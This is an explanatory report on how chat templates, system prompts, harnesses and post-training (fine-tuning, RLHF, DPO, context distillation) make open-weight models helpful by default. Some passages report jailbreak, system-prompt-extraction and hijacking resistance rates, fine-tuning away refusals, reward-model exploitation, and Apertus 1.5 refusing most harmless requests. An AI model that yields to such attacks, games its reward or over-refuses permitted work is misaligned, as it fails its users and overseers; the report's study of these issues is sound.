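# Why Open-Weight AI Models Act as Helpful Assistants by Default

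## What a default is, and the layers that can produce it

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. To generate text, software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Training adjusts the network's parameters, which are numbers also called weights. Some developers, including Meta (Llama), Alibaba (Qwen), Google (Gemma) and the Allen Institute for AI (Olmo), publish their models' weights for anyone to download and run. Most people use versions of these models made for chat or for work with software tools, and those versions act as helpful assistants from the first message. They answer questions, follow instructions and carry out tasks even when nobody has told them to be helpful.

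Predicting the next token does not obviously lead to acting as a helpful assistant. A chat product also has several parts besides the network, and any of them could produce this behaviour.

### One request, two models

Suppose somebody types "My script crashes on line 12" and nothing else. A base model, which is trained only to predict the next token in a large body of text, would continue this sentence as the opening of a document, not necessarily as a request. Many documents that open this way are forum posts, so a likely continuation is more of the same post (the error message, the Python version, "any ideas?"), then another user asking to see the code, and perhaps, later, the fix. The version of that model released for chat would more probably start with the usual causes, propose a fix and ask to see line 12.

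The script is invented, but published comparisons look much like it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) compares how two large models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Both correctly name George W. Bush. Llama 3.1 405B Base then runs on through the governor of Florida, an executive order, a deadline in an internet gambling law and some calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training for chat, adds only the dates of Bush's two terms and stops after two sentences.

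Sebastian Raschka, who writes teaching material on language models, traces the difference to the training text, which includes tutorials, news articles, forum threads and transcripts. These sources "do not share one assistant policy". Some contain direct answers, while others contain unfinished questions or quoted mistakes. A base model may therefore repeat the question, add a second one or write both sides of a conversation, any of which can be a good prediction but a poor reply. Base models can answer questions, but they have no settled policy of doing so for the user. If the prompt ends with "Question: What is the capital of France? Answer:", then "Paris" is the natural continuation.

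### The parts of a chat system

Post-training supplies that policy. It covers all training that follows next-token training on large corpora and shapes how the model responds. Lambert divides it into three methods: supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example responses; preference training, which makes responses that judges rank higher more probable; and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. Developers release the resulting post-trained model under labels such as "chat", "instruct" or "thinking". The helpful character it writes as is called the assistant persona. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) treats this persona literally as a character in a dialogue, whose lines the network predicts.

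The line between base and post-trained models can be blurry. Many developers add a mid-training stage, which continues next-token training on a smaller, selected dataset. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a mid-training mix of 100 billion tokens that includes instruction data and written-out reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. A model released as "base" may therefore already tend to answer prompts.

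An open-weight release lets anyone download the trained parameters, but it doesn't necessarily include the training data or code. Ettinger and colleagues reserve "fully open" for releases that also include the data and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different points in training.

Next comes the chat template, the fixed markup that turns a conversation into the single sequence of tokens the network reads. A conversation is a list of messages, each with a role (system, user, assistant, or tool for the results of a tool call). For example, a conversation might have the system message "You are a concise coding helper" and the user message about line 12. In the style of ChatML, an early format from OpenAI that many others copied, the rendered string starts with a marker that opens a message, the word "system", the system text and a marker that closes the message.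 The user message follows in the same pattern, with the word "user" in place of "system". The string then ends with an opening marker and the word "assistant".

That unfinished ending makes a reply the most probable continuation. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of a widely used software library for open models, explains that all such models "continue a sequence of tokens", whether or not they have had chat training. Without the assistant marker, a chat model may therefore carry on writing the user's message. Templates can differ even between models trained from the same base, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, which use different markers for the same roles. Hugging Face warns of drastically worse performance with the wrong markers. A base model is not guaranteed to interpret chat markers as intended.

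The system prompt is the text in the first slot, usually written by whoever deploys the model. It can hold the date, a role to play or an instruction to correct unwanted behaviour. In Hugging Face's worked example, the system prompt describes a friendly chatbot that always responds in the style of a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. Zephyr-7B replies, in pirate dialect, that helicopters are flying machines and the answer is none. The dialect clearly comes from the system prompt. The patient answer to a silly question could come from the words "friendly chatbot", from the assistant marker at the end of the template or from the weights, and the output alone doesn't show which.

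The agent harness is the outermost layer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the formula "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness", where the harness is a program that builds the prompts, processes the answers, calls external tools, tracks state and repeats the cycle until the task ends. *Harness Engineering* (2026) uses a broader definition that includes everything except the model. In the crashing script example, the model might write a request to open the file. The harness opens it and returns the contents, the model writes an edit, and the harness applies the edit, runs the script and reports whether it still crashes. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats an ordinary one-shot answer as the degenerate case of this process, in which the agent may call the model only once and cannot act on anything outside.

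### Default behaviour in symbols

A little notation keeps these parts separate. Let u be the user's message, s the system prompt and T the template, so that T(s, u) is the rendered string. The model then defines a probability for every possible response y:

p(y | T(s, u))

The weights are the parameters of p. Replacing the base model with its post-trained version changes only p, while editing the system prompt changes only s. Since the model writes one token at a time, the expression is shorthand for the product of each response token's probability given T(s, u) and the response tokens before it.

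Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, define default behaviour as the responses a model gives to a neutrally framed prompt, one that specifies no perspective and brings no earlier interaction with it. They study opinions and values, but the definition carries over to helpfulness. Leave s empty, let u contain a request or a remark with no word about how to treat it, and the default is whatever p(y | T(s, u)) makes probable. (An empty s is not always empty in practice, because some templates insert a system prompt of their own.)

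The same paper distinguishes the default from steerability, which is how faithfully the model departs from its default when explicitly prompted to. For example, an assistant may suggest recipes with animal products by default but switch to vegan ones once it learns that the user is vegan. A model can have a strong default and still be fully steerable, so the fact that a prompt can override a behaviour is no evidence that the behaviour came from a prompt.

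Any term in the expression can produce a default. Marks and colleagues describe an early method in which the context alone did so. Researchers gave a pre-trained model fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant, then sampled the assistant's next line. The model was a predictor with no assistant training. The sample conversations made helpful replies the most likely continuation, and removing them removes that effect, so the behaviour was purely prompt-induced.

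The chat template itself affects what a model writes. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) reports an experiment in which fourteen models each wrote fifty responses to "Write a metaphor about time." With the template, the responses mostly described time as a river or a weaver. Without it, the same weights also produced metaphors involving mirrors, architects, currencies and shadows. Someone who saw only the templated responses might well attribute their similarity to the weights.

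In other cases the behaviour comes almost entirely from the weights. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) examines sycophancy, roughly the tendency to go along with an answer someone else suggests. The study ran every base model in the chat template of its post-trained sibling and every post-trained model as plain text, and changing the format neither created nor removed the sycophancy. However, adding "User" and "Assistant" labels to the plain text changed whether an OLMo 2 base model deferred more to the user or to a professor.

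Weights and template can also both contribute to a default. Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, asked eight pairs of base and post-trained models about themselves and counted disclaimers like "I'm just an AI." Base models produced them in 12% of responses, post-trained models without the template in 36%, and post-trained models with it in 53%. So 24 percentage points came with the new weights and another 17 with the template. Maczan did not run base models inside a template, so the 17 points might depend on post-training having taught the models what the template's markers mean. The study also measures how models describe themselves, not how helpful they are. Still, the experiment suits the question because it changes one factor at a time and holds the others fixed.

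For an agent, the expression applies once per step. The model's first output comes from p given T(s, u). The harness then carries out the requested action, adds the result to the context and calls the model again, so the harness controls what every later context contains and when the run ends. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) studies coding agents by holding the model constant across 35 releases of the harness, so that changes in quality can be traced to the harness. An update can change the agent's behavior on identical weights by altering the available tools, the handling of context or the stopping condition.

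A trained-in default is one that persists when researchers remove the template, system prompt and harness or hold them fixed, because it lies in the weights. Holding them fixed matters as much as removing them, because post-training uses the template's markers throughout and a model may show a learned behaviour fully only when those markers are present. If the base model does not show that behaviour inside the same template, the difference still comes from the post-trained weights.

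### Three things called "helpful"

"Helpful" covers at least three behaviours, which the crashing script can illustrate. The first is answering what the user asked, here by explaining what probably went wrong on line 12. The second is completing a task in several steps with tools, here by opening the file, then editing it and running the script until the crash is gone. The third is taking initiative by starting useful work that nobody requested, such as writing a test for the repaired function or fixing a second bug on line 40.

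Answering is a property of a single response y, while completing a task is a property of the whole run, including what the harness contributes. Initiative can be observed only when u contains no request for the work in question, or no request at all.

A model can show one of these kinds of helpfulness without the others. A chat model with no harness can describe the repair but has no means of making it. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that agency is not located in the model alone but emerges from its coupling with the environment. That describes task completion well, but not answering, which needs no tools. An agent may also repair line 12 and stop, which is completion without initiative, or reorganise the user's folders while the script still crashes. Developers do not rely on training for one kind of helpfulness to produce the others. Ettinger and colleagues, for example,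 added data made specifically for function calling (the writing of tool requests) to the fine-tuning set of their chat model. A finding that a model answers questions by default therefore leaves open whether it will finish a job, and is even weaker evidence of what it does when it has no job.

### What open weights make testable

Companies sell access to closed models over the internet through an interface called an API. A researcher studying a closed model this way supplies s and u and receives y. The company normally applies the template on its own machines, and as Lambert notes, OpenAI and other providers place higher-level instructions above the customer's system message and may or may not reveal them. The researcher therefore cannot be sure the context is neutral, and also rarely has the base model for comparison.

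*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) shows the contrast within one project, in which models judged whether a German text came from a human or an AI. In pilot work with four closed commercial models, Laubrock could reword the prompt, collect the verdicts and ask for confidence ratings. With six open-weight base models and their post-trained versions, he could also train probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property off the network's internal activations. The probes separated human from AI texts well, but the models' own answers did not, and post-training made those answers less sensitive to the difference on average.

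Two of the model families came with checkpoints from each stage of post-training, which let Laubrock trace the change in those families to supervised fine-tuning. To find where in the network the change occurred, he then joined the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another, and copied internal states between checkpoints at chosen positions in the prompt. Laubrock was studying how models judge authorship, not helpfulness, but neither method is specific to authorship.

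Open weights also permit activation steering, in which researchers add a chosen direction to a model's internal activations as it writes to see how the output changes. Maczan computed a "disclaimer" direction in three post-trained models and added it with the template switched off. The disclaimer rate rose to at least the level the template had produced. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, it rose from 33% to 53%, compared with 52% with the template. A random direction of the same size had little effect in two of the models, but it cut disclaimers by 25 percentage points in Qwen 2.5 7B. Maczan could not explain why, so the Qwen result deserves less weight.

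Which of these tests a researcher can run depends on what the developer released. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation between models, assembled 21 public checkpoints from seven model lineages, with a base, an SFT and a further-trained version of each. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) announces checkpoints from every major stage between pre-training and reinforcement learning, along with the data mixtures and training code, and the Olmo 3 release includes similar materials. Other releases include much less. Qwen 3 32B has no public base model, so a researcher can remove its chat template and read its activations but cannot run the same prompt on the weights from before post-training.

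## Why developers put the default in the weights instead of the prompt

In 2021, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic turned a pre-trained model into an assistant using only fourteen sample conversations in its context. They wanted the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, a list that Lambert calls "arguably the first public character spec" in *Lecture 13* of his course on post-training. However, every request had to include the sample conversations. They also trained the conversations' effect into the weights, a procedure called context distillation.

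### Training a prompt into the weights

Context distillation uses two copies of one model. The teacher keeps its original weights and reads the prompt. The student reads only the user's input, and training changes its weights to minimise

KL(p(y | C, x) || p_θ(y | x))

C is the prompt, x is the input and y is a possible response. The left term is the teacher's probability for y with the prompt, and the right term is the student's probability for y without it. θ is the weights that training may change. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how poorly the student's distribution approximates the teacher's. It is the sum, over all responses, of the teacher's probability times the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. The sum is zero only if the two copies assign every response the same probability. Training averages this sum over many inputs x.

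In a simplified example, the message about line 12 has only two possible responses, a proposed fix and more of the forum post. The prompted teacher gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the untrained student gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence is then 0.8 ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.9), or about 1.36. It falls to zero when the student also reaches 0.8 and 0.2, and the student then proposes a fix as often as the teacher does, with no prompt.

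The teacher's weights are frozen, so training can change only one part of the divergence, the average of −log p_θ(y | x) over the teacher's responses, which is the ordinary next-token loss. A developer can therefore have the prompted model write responses, delete the prompt, and fine-tune the model on the remaining text, without anyone writing or ranking anything by hand. The drawback is that this objective trains the model only to match the prompted teacher, not to improve on it.

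Researchers are still refining the method. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that the older version trains the student on the teacher's text, but in use the student must continue its own text, including any mistakes. In their version, the student writes the response, and training compares the student's and teacher's probabilities at each token. They also reverse the divergence, which pushes the student towards responses to which the teacher gives high probability, instead of spreading its own probability over everything the teacher might write.

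They tested this on system prompts that other researchers had optimised for particular tasks. On medical questions, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 68.4% without the prompt and 72.2% with it. With no prompt, it scored 75.2% after older-style distillation and 76.7% after the new version. On a safety classification task, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct scored 69.5% with the prompt, 83.3% after the older distillation and 83.1% after the new version. So distillation can preserve or even exceed a prompt's benefit. But the student models were trained on examples of the same task they were tested on, and they had already been post-trained, so these scores are weak evidence about turning a base model into an assistant.

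### The InstructGPT comparison

In 2022, OpenAI directly compared prompting and training using its closed model GPT-3 (Ouyang, Wu et al., *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The researchers hired about 40 contractors to write sample responses and rank the model's outputs. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on the samples, then used the rankings in reinforcement learning to produce InstructGPT.

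The prompted model in the comparison was GPT-3 with a few-shot prefix, a block of text with worked examples placed before the user's instruction. Two of the researchers competed to find this prefix, each spending an hour with GPT-3 and proposing two candidates. The winner was the prefix whose outputs scored highest with a reward model, a network trained to predict the contractors' rankings.

Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time (plus or minus 3 points), and to GPT-3 with the prefix 71% of the time (plus or minus 4). Those rates are odds of about 5.7 to 1 and 2.4 to 1. The usual model of paired comparisons adds log-odds, and by that measure the prefix closed roughly half the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT. Fine-tuning on the sample responses alone beat the prefix, and adding reinforcement learning improved the results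 further.

The test may explain some of this gap. Its prompts were written for InstructGPT models, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. They repeated the comparison on prompts written for GPT-3 and found little change, but they left out the prefixed version because those prompts were already designed to work with GPT-3. The 71% therefore comes from one set of prompts and one prefix, and a longer search might have found a better prefix.

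Fine-tuning did not always beat prompting. It worked better when the training data resembled what people wanted from the model. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions. Those models did about as well as GPT-3 with the prefix and worse than the model fine-tuned on the contractors' responses. Academic tasks such as classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what API customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

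When the InstructGPT project began, the researchers had to ask contractors to write the first instructions because GPT-3's users seldom sent any. Those users had presumably learned to phrase a request as text to be continued. With InstructGPT they could just ask for what they wanted. The paper describes the model's improved truthfulness as "the default", since nobody had to tell it to be truthful.

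Developers have kept this general recipe and added to it. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a family of open models from Switzerland, describes supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and preference training, with one more stage for the 8B model. In that stage, a judge model reads the 8B model's answer to a prompt alongside the project's charter, a written statement of how the model should behave, and writes feedback on how the answer could follow the charter more closely. A form of self-distillation then trains the model on that feedback. Much like C in the 2021 objective, the charter shapes training, and the finished model can work without it. Lambert sees a wider pattern in which new model properties start in the product, then move into post-training and later into pre-training.

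### Reasons that apply to open weights

A company that serves its model through an API can keep its own instructions above the customer's. But when a developer publishes the weights, whoever runs the model writes the system prompt or leaves it blank, and the developer can't correct it later.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a version of this reason when it warns that, after release, attackers could fine-tune the models to remove refusals, and OpenAI would have no way to add protections or revoke access. Businesses may also need to rebuild safeguards that OpenAI's own products supply around the model. The models are therefore "designed to follow OpenAI's safety policies by default", while others decide how to keep their own systems safe. This is a reason for training in refusals, and extending it to helpfulness is an inference, though a natural one, since a base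 model without a system prompt may simply continue the user's text. OpenAI describes the models' ChatGPT-like personality as a result of using similar reinforcement learning, not as a goal.

The same card has evidence that a system prompt is a weaker safeguard on these models than on a closed one. gpt-oss-120b did about as well as OpenAI's closed o4-mini on a standard set of jailbreaks (prompts built to get around refusals), but worse when a user message tried to override a system message. It protected its system prompt from extraction 83% of the time, against 99% for o4-mini, and resisted a hijacking attempt 78% of the time, against 92%. OpenAI concludes that developers may be less able to stop jailbreaks with a system message on gpt-oss than OpenAI is on o4-mini. It adds that developers can fine-tune the model instead, which again means changing the weights.

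A prompt also takes up context. *In-Context Alignment* (2023) got the base version of Llama 2 to chat by retrieving relevant sample exchanges from a pool of 9,716 and placing them before each question. The samples could fill 3,000 tokens, which left 1,000 for the response. Space is now much less of a problem, because gpt-oss has a context length of 131,072 tokens and the same samples would fill about 2% of it. But Ye and colleagues point out that long system prompts also add computation and delay, and that whatever a model learned from its context disappears when the context is reset.

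Reliability is the reason with the most direct evidence, mainly that raters preferred InstructGPT to prompted GPT-3 71% of the time. Lambert ranks ways of changing a model's character by effect and effort and puts prompting lowest, saying that it "gets shockingly far, but not stable". He says training creates a stable persona that underlies every conversation. Researchers have since tested trained and prompted characters by asking models to drop them, and the models were more likely to keep the trained ones.

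People who download a chat model or run it through a public benchmark usually test it as released. OpenAI ran the main gpt-oss benchmarks with the model's default system prompt and reports default performance unless it notes otherwise. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the Allen Institute's earlier models, presents both base and instruct versions as competitive with other open-weight models of their size. A model that needed a carefully written prompt to be useful would do badly in such comparisons. Developers therefore have an incentive to build the behaviour into the weights, though this is an inference from how they report results, not a reason they give in these documents.

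Developers do leave some things to the prompt. *Apertus* (2025), the report on the first Apertus models, recommends a system prompt for running them as a general chatbot. The prompt covers the bot's identity, origin and capabilities, summarises the charter, and adds instructions on context and style. The system prompt for the gpt-oss models sets their reasoning effort ("Reasoning: low", for example) and states which tools are available. Most of these settings vary between deployments, so it would make little sense to fix them in the weights. The charter summary, however, repeats what the Apertus developers were also training into the model, which suggests they did not rely wholly on either the prompt or the weights.

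### The case against a strong default

When a developer puts a default in the weights, everyone who downloads the model receives that developer's choice. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their training matched GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and themselves, rather than to broader "human values".

The Apertus project shows how a default can serve its developers' aims but hinder users. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) reports the project's own figures for Apertus 1.5. The 8B model's score for agreement with the charter rose from 33 after supervised fine-tuning to 67 after the last training stage. Over the same period, its refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones rose from 3.6% to 81.5% on a deliberately hard test set, and the 70B model's rose from 2.9% to 67.6%. Most of the increase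 in refusals came during preference training, which *Apertus 1.5* credits with gains of 8.7 points in chat and 13.1 in tool use for the 8B model, so users who want those gains also get the refusals.

Other users don't need an assistant. *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) trained a small Mistral model to label proteins in a fixed format. It started from the base version so that fine-tuning could set the format "without competing with prior instruction tuning". A broader concern, which researchers have measured, is that post-training makes models harder to steer towards other perspectives.

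Open weights offer a partial answer, because a user who dislikes the default can train it away. OpenAI did this itself when it tested what an attacker might achieve. It gave gpt-oss-120b extra reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, an approach it describes as potentially "highly effective", and did not release the resulting models. But retraining takes data, hardware and skill that many users lack, and it starts from weights that post-training has already changed. Publishing the base model is a better answer, because people can then start from a model that doesn't yet reflect the developer's choices about the assistant.

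Many developers do publish one, though not for every model:

| Release | Public base weights? | Documented by |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | Yes | Lambert |
| Gemma 3 4B and 12B (Google) | Yes | Laubrock |
| Qwen3 8B (Alibaba) | Yes | Laubrock |
| OLMo 2 7B (Allen Institute) | Yes, plus checkpoints from post-training | Laubrock |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Yes, plus checkpoints from post-training | Laubrock |
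| Ministral 3 3B (Mistral) | Yes | *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* |
| gpt-oss-120b and 20b (OpenAI) | No, only post-trained reasoning models | OpenAI |

Alibaba publishes base versions of some models but not others, such as Qwen3 32B. Developers also differ in what they want from a base model. *Ministral 3* (2026) compares Mistral's 3B, 8B and 14B base models with those of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 on benchmarks, as products in their own right. The Allen Institute says in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* that it wants to let others reproduce and extend its work, and it also releases its data, code and training logs. OpenAI's worry about attackers is a plausible motive for withholding a base model that has had no refusal training, but this is a guess.

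The Allen Institute also offers something between a base model and a full assistant. Laubrock lists three lines of post-training that start from the same Olmo 3 7B base: one for explicit reasoning, one for conversation, and one called RL-Zero, which applies reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning. But even the base model was trained on instruction data during mid-training, a stage that Ettinger and colleagues report raised its combined mathematics score from 23.5 to 59.8. Someone who downloads the base model to avoid the assistant's training still gets the effects of that stage.

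## How fine-tuning and preference training make helpful answers the default

### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning starts from finished conversations. One example might pair the message about line 12 with a reply that names the likely cause and gives a corrected line. The chat template turns the pair into a single string, with an end marker after the reply. Training then raises the probability of the string token by token, as in pre-training, except that a mask decides which tokens count:

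L(θ) = −Σ_t m_t log p_θ(z_t | z_1, …, z_{t−1})

Here z_t is the t-th token of the string, and m_t is usually 1 for tokens in the assistant's turn and 0 for all others. The user's message is still context for the reply, but the model's predictions of that message don't count toward the loss. If the model gives the first token of the reply a probability of 0.05, that token adds about 3.0 to the loss, compared with about 0.1 at a probability of 0.9.

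Over many examples, the model learns that an answer follows the assistant marker, whatever the user wrote before it. Developers usually count the end marker as part of the assistant's turn, so the model also learns to stop there instead of writing the user's next message. If the examples contain no instruction to be helpful, training adjusts the weights so that the model replies helpfully without one. Developers use the same effect in context distillation when they delete the prompt before training.

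Fine-tuning on examples treats only the target response as correct. Dierking and colleagues note that a model free to fit its training data perfectly would give that response a probability of one. An equally good reply worded differently would get a probability of zero, and the loss has no term for a reply that is merely worse. Lambert similarly contrasts fine-tuning on examples, which updates the model one token at a time, with preference training, which uses feedback on the whole response and includes examples of what to avoid.

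### From comparisons to a reward

Preference training uses pairs. Each pair has a prompt x, a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use the pairs to train a reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and returns a number r(x, y). The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the difference between two rewards determines how often a judge prefers one response to the other:

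P(y_c beats y_r) = σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

When two responses have equal rewards, each is expected to win half the comparisons. When the rewards differ by 1, the higher-reward response is expected to win about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until its reward gaps match the recorded choices.

The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more probable. But the reward model only approximates what people want, and a language model trained hard against it can find responses that score well without being good. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Writing π for the model in training and π_base for the starting model, the objective is

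max over π of E_{y∼π}[r(x, y)] − (1/β) KL(π(·|x) || π_base(·|x))

The first term is the average reward of the model's own responses. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the earlier discussion of distillation, and here it measures how far π has moved from π_base. The best possible π has a simple form:

π*(y|x) = π_base(y|x) exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Written in terms of π*, the objective is (1/β)[log Z(x) − KL(π || π*)]. Training cannot change Z(x), so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens when π equals π*.

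In this notation, which Dierking and colleagues use, β is the inverse temperature, so a larger β means a weaker pull towards the base model. By contrast, in the usual notation for direct preference optimisation (DPO, described below), a larger β means a stronger pull.

Suppose a prompt has two kinds of reply, a helpful answer and more of the forum post. The base model gives the helpful answer a probability of 0.2, and its reward is higher by 1. The formula multiplies the odds of the helpful answer, which start at 0.25, by e^β:

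| β | Odds multiplied by | Probability of the helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 20.1 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 148.4 | 0.97 |

With a reward gap of 1, judges would still choose the other reply 27% of the time, yet at β = 5 the model gives the helpful answer 97% of the time. This fairly modest preference becomes a near-certain default because training maximizes average reward instead of matching how often judges prefer each response.

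The formula can only multiply existing probabilities, so a helpful answer with a starting probability of 0.001 would reach just 0.13 at β = 5. This is one reason to fine-tune on examples first, and the "base" in the formula is normally the fine-tuned model. Lambert likewise writes that RLHF needs a strong starting point.

DPO aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model. Solving the formula for the reward gives

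r(x, y) = (1/β) log(π*(y|x) / π_base(y|x)) + (1/β) log Z(x)

The last term is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one reward from the other. A developer can therefore train the language model directly on the pairs with the loss

−log σ( b log(π_θ(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)) − b log(π_θ(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)) )

where π_ref is the frozen starting model and b = 1/β. Papers on DPO generally write β for this b, hence the reversal. The loss falls when the chosen response gains probability relative to the rejected one, with each measured against the starting model.

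Dierking and colleagues found that one-sided training can quickly change a model's default. They trained models on multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, always favouring the same side of a cultural value, such as individualism over collectivism. Under supervised fine-tuning, the models chose the trained side on nearly all held-out questions well before the end of the first pass through the data. The shift also appeared on two topics left out of training, work and family, and in answers the models wrote in their own words. RLHF on Llama 3.1 and DPO on the closed GPT-4.1 mini moved the default in the same direction. The experiment tested opinions rather than helpfulness, and real post-training mixes many aims, but it supports the idea that a default learned on some prompts spreads to others.

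### The Olmo 3 recipe

Olmo 3 is a good case to follow in detail because the Allen Institute published the data and a checkpoint for every stage. Its Instruct models, meant for chat and tool use without written-out reasoning, went through three stages, which Ettinger and colleagues document:

| Stage | Amount | Source of the training signal |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2,152,112 prompts | Example responses, many from other models |
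| Preference training (DPO) | 259,922 pairs | Stronger against weaker models, and a GPT-4.1 judge |
| Reinforcement learning | 171,950 prompts | Answer checkers, code tests and a judge model |

About 302,000 of the first stage's prompts, or 14%, come from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with chatbots. Coding accounts for about 329,000 prompts, mathematics for 270,000, tool use for 228,000, and safety for 110,000. The conversations seem to have a larger effect than their share of the data would suggest. In trials on the older OLMo 2, the team added one kind of data at a time to a mix of 100,000 examples and measured the model's score on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge model compares a model's replies with a baseline model's. Adding WildChat raised the score from 5.8 to 19.2, while no other addition raised it above 6.8.

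Many of the example replies came from existing assistants. The team replaced older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 responses with ones from GPT-4.1 and filtered out text that mentioned other developers. The Instruct model started from the fine-tuned version of Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning model, rather than from the base model. The roughly 2.3 million examples used to fine-tune Think came from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). Olmo's default manner is therefore partly copied from other assistants. Starting from the reasoning-trained model raised a test model's average over ten benchmarks from 44.5 to 47.8, but raised its AlpacaEval score only from 27.0 to 27.1.

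The preference stage relies on other models instead of human raters. For many prompts, the chosen response comes from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 and the rejected one from the 0.6-billion version, because the team assumes the larger model writes better replies. For others, GPT-4.1 scores four responses, two of which always come from weaker models, and the team keeps the best and the worst. Another 10,000 prompts are multi-turn conversations in which the chosen and rejected versions differ only in the last turn.

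The contrast between the chosen and rejected responses mattered more than the quality of the chosen ones. When the team fine-tuned an early 7B Think model on the chosen responses alone, its benchmark average fell from 70.3 to 64.5. Using the same responses in DPO, paired with rejected ones from the small model, raised the average from 70.3 to 72.9.

Olmo 3 uses DPO with β = 5 in the usual notation. It also divides each logarithm in the loss by the response's length in tokens, so this value is not comparable with the β = 5 in the earlier example.

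The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). About 64,000 prompts are mathematics problems, which a program marks right or wrong, and 20,000 are coding problems with tests. Another 38,000 set constraints on the response that a program can check. The remaining 50,000 or so are general chat, where the reward is not verifiable and a Qwen 3 32B judge instead gives a score between 0 and 1. The judge's instructions list helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, creativity and an appropriate level of detail.

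For each prompt, the model writes eight responses, and training compares each one's reward with the group's average. If two of eight solutions are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct ones get a weight of +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. If all eight rewards are the same, every weight is zero, so the team discards the group. The objective has no KL penalty, so the formula for π* does not describe this stage. Instead, limits on the size of each update and a fairly short run (450 steps for the 7B model) restrict how much the model changes.

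### What each stage changed

Ettinger and colleagues tested the 32B Instruct model after every stage:

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Harmless but suspicious-looking requests answered (%) | 86.9 | 99.6 | 98.8 |
| Disguised harmful requests refused (%) | 83.5 | 51.5 | 60.5 |
| IFEval, checkable instructions followed | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
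| MATH, mathematics problems | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |

The model already followed instructions after fine-tuning, and preference training hardly changed this. Preference training most affected how willingly the model answered and how highly the judge rated its answers. Refusals of harmless requests fell from about 13% to under 1%, but the model also answered many more harmful requests, which suggests that DPO made it more compliant in general, not just better at telling the two apart. In Apertus 1.5, preference training instead sharply increased refusals of harmless requests. Whether the method makes a model more compliant or more likely to refuse evidently depends on which responses the developers mark as preferred.

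Part of the rise in the AlpacaEval score from 42.2 to 69.7 may come from the model learning GPT-4.1's preferences. The team used GPT-4.1 as the benchmark's judge, and it had also picked many of the winners in the preference data. Both training stages used prompts from many of the same sources, so the gain does not come from new topics.

Reinforcement learning then raised the 32B model's mathematics scores further but lowered its AlpacaEval score by ten points. The 7B model shows a similar but smaller pattern, with AlpacaEval scores of 21.8, 43.3 and 40.9. In a separate run on instruction-following data alone, the researchers saw chat quality drop as instruction scores rose. They credit the judge's rewards for general chat with preventing this in the mixed run. The 32B model's chat score fell even with those rewards, so this stage does not explain its chat manner well.

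These tests leave out the base model, so they cannot show how much fine-tuning contributed. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) includes the base model in a test of whether OLMo 2 7B can recall information from its context. Failures fell from 194 in 400 for the base model to 58 after supervised fine-tuning, then only to 49 and 48 after the later stages. The test measures recall rather than helpfulness, and the study did not isolate the training objectives, but the result is consistent with the view that fine-tuning makes the model use its context to answer and preference training changes what kind of answer it gives.

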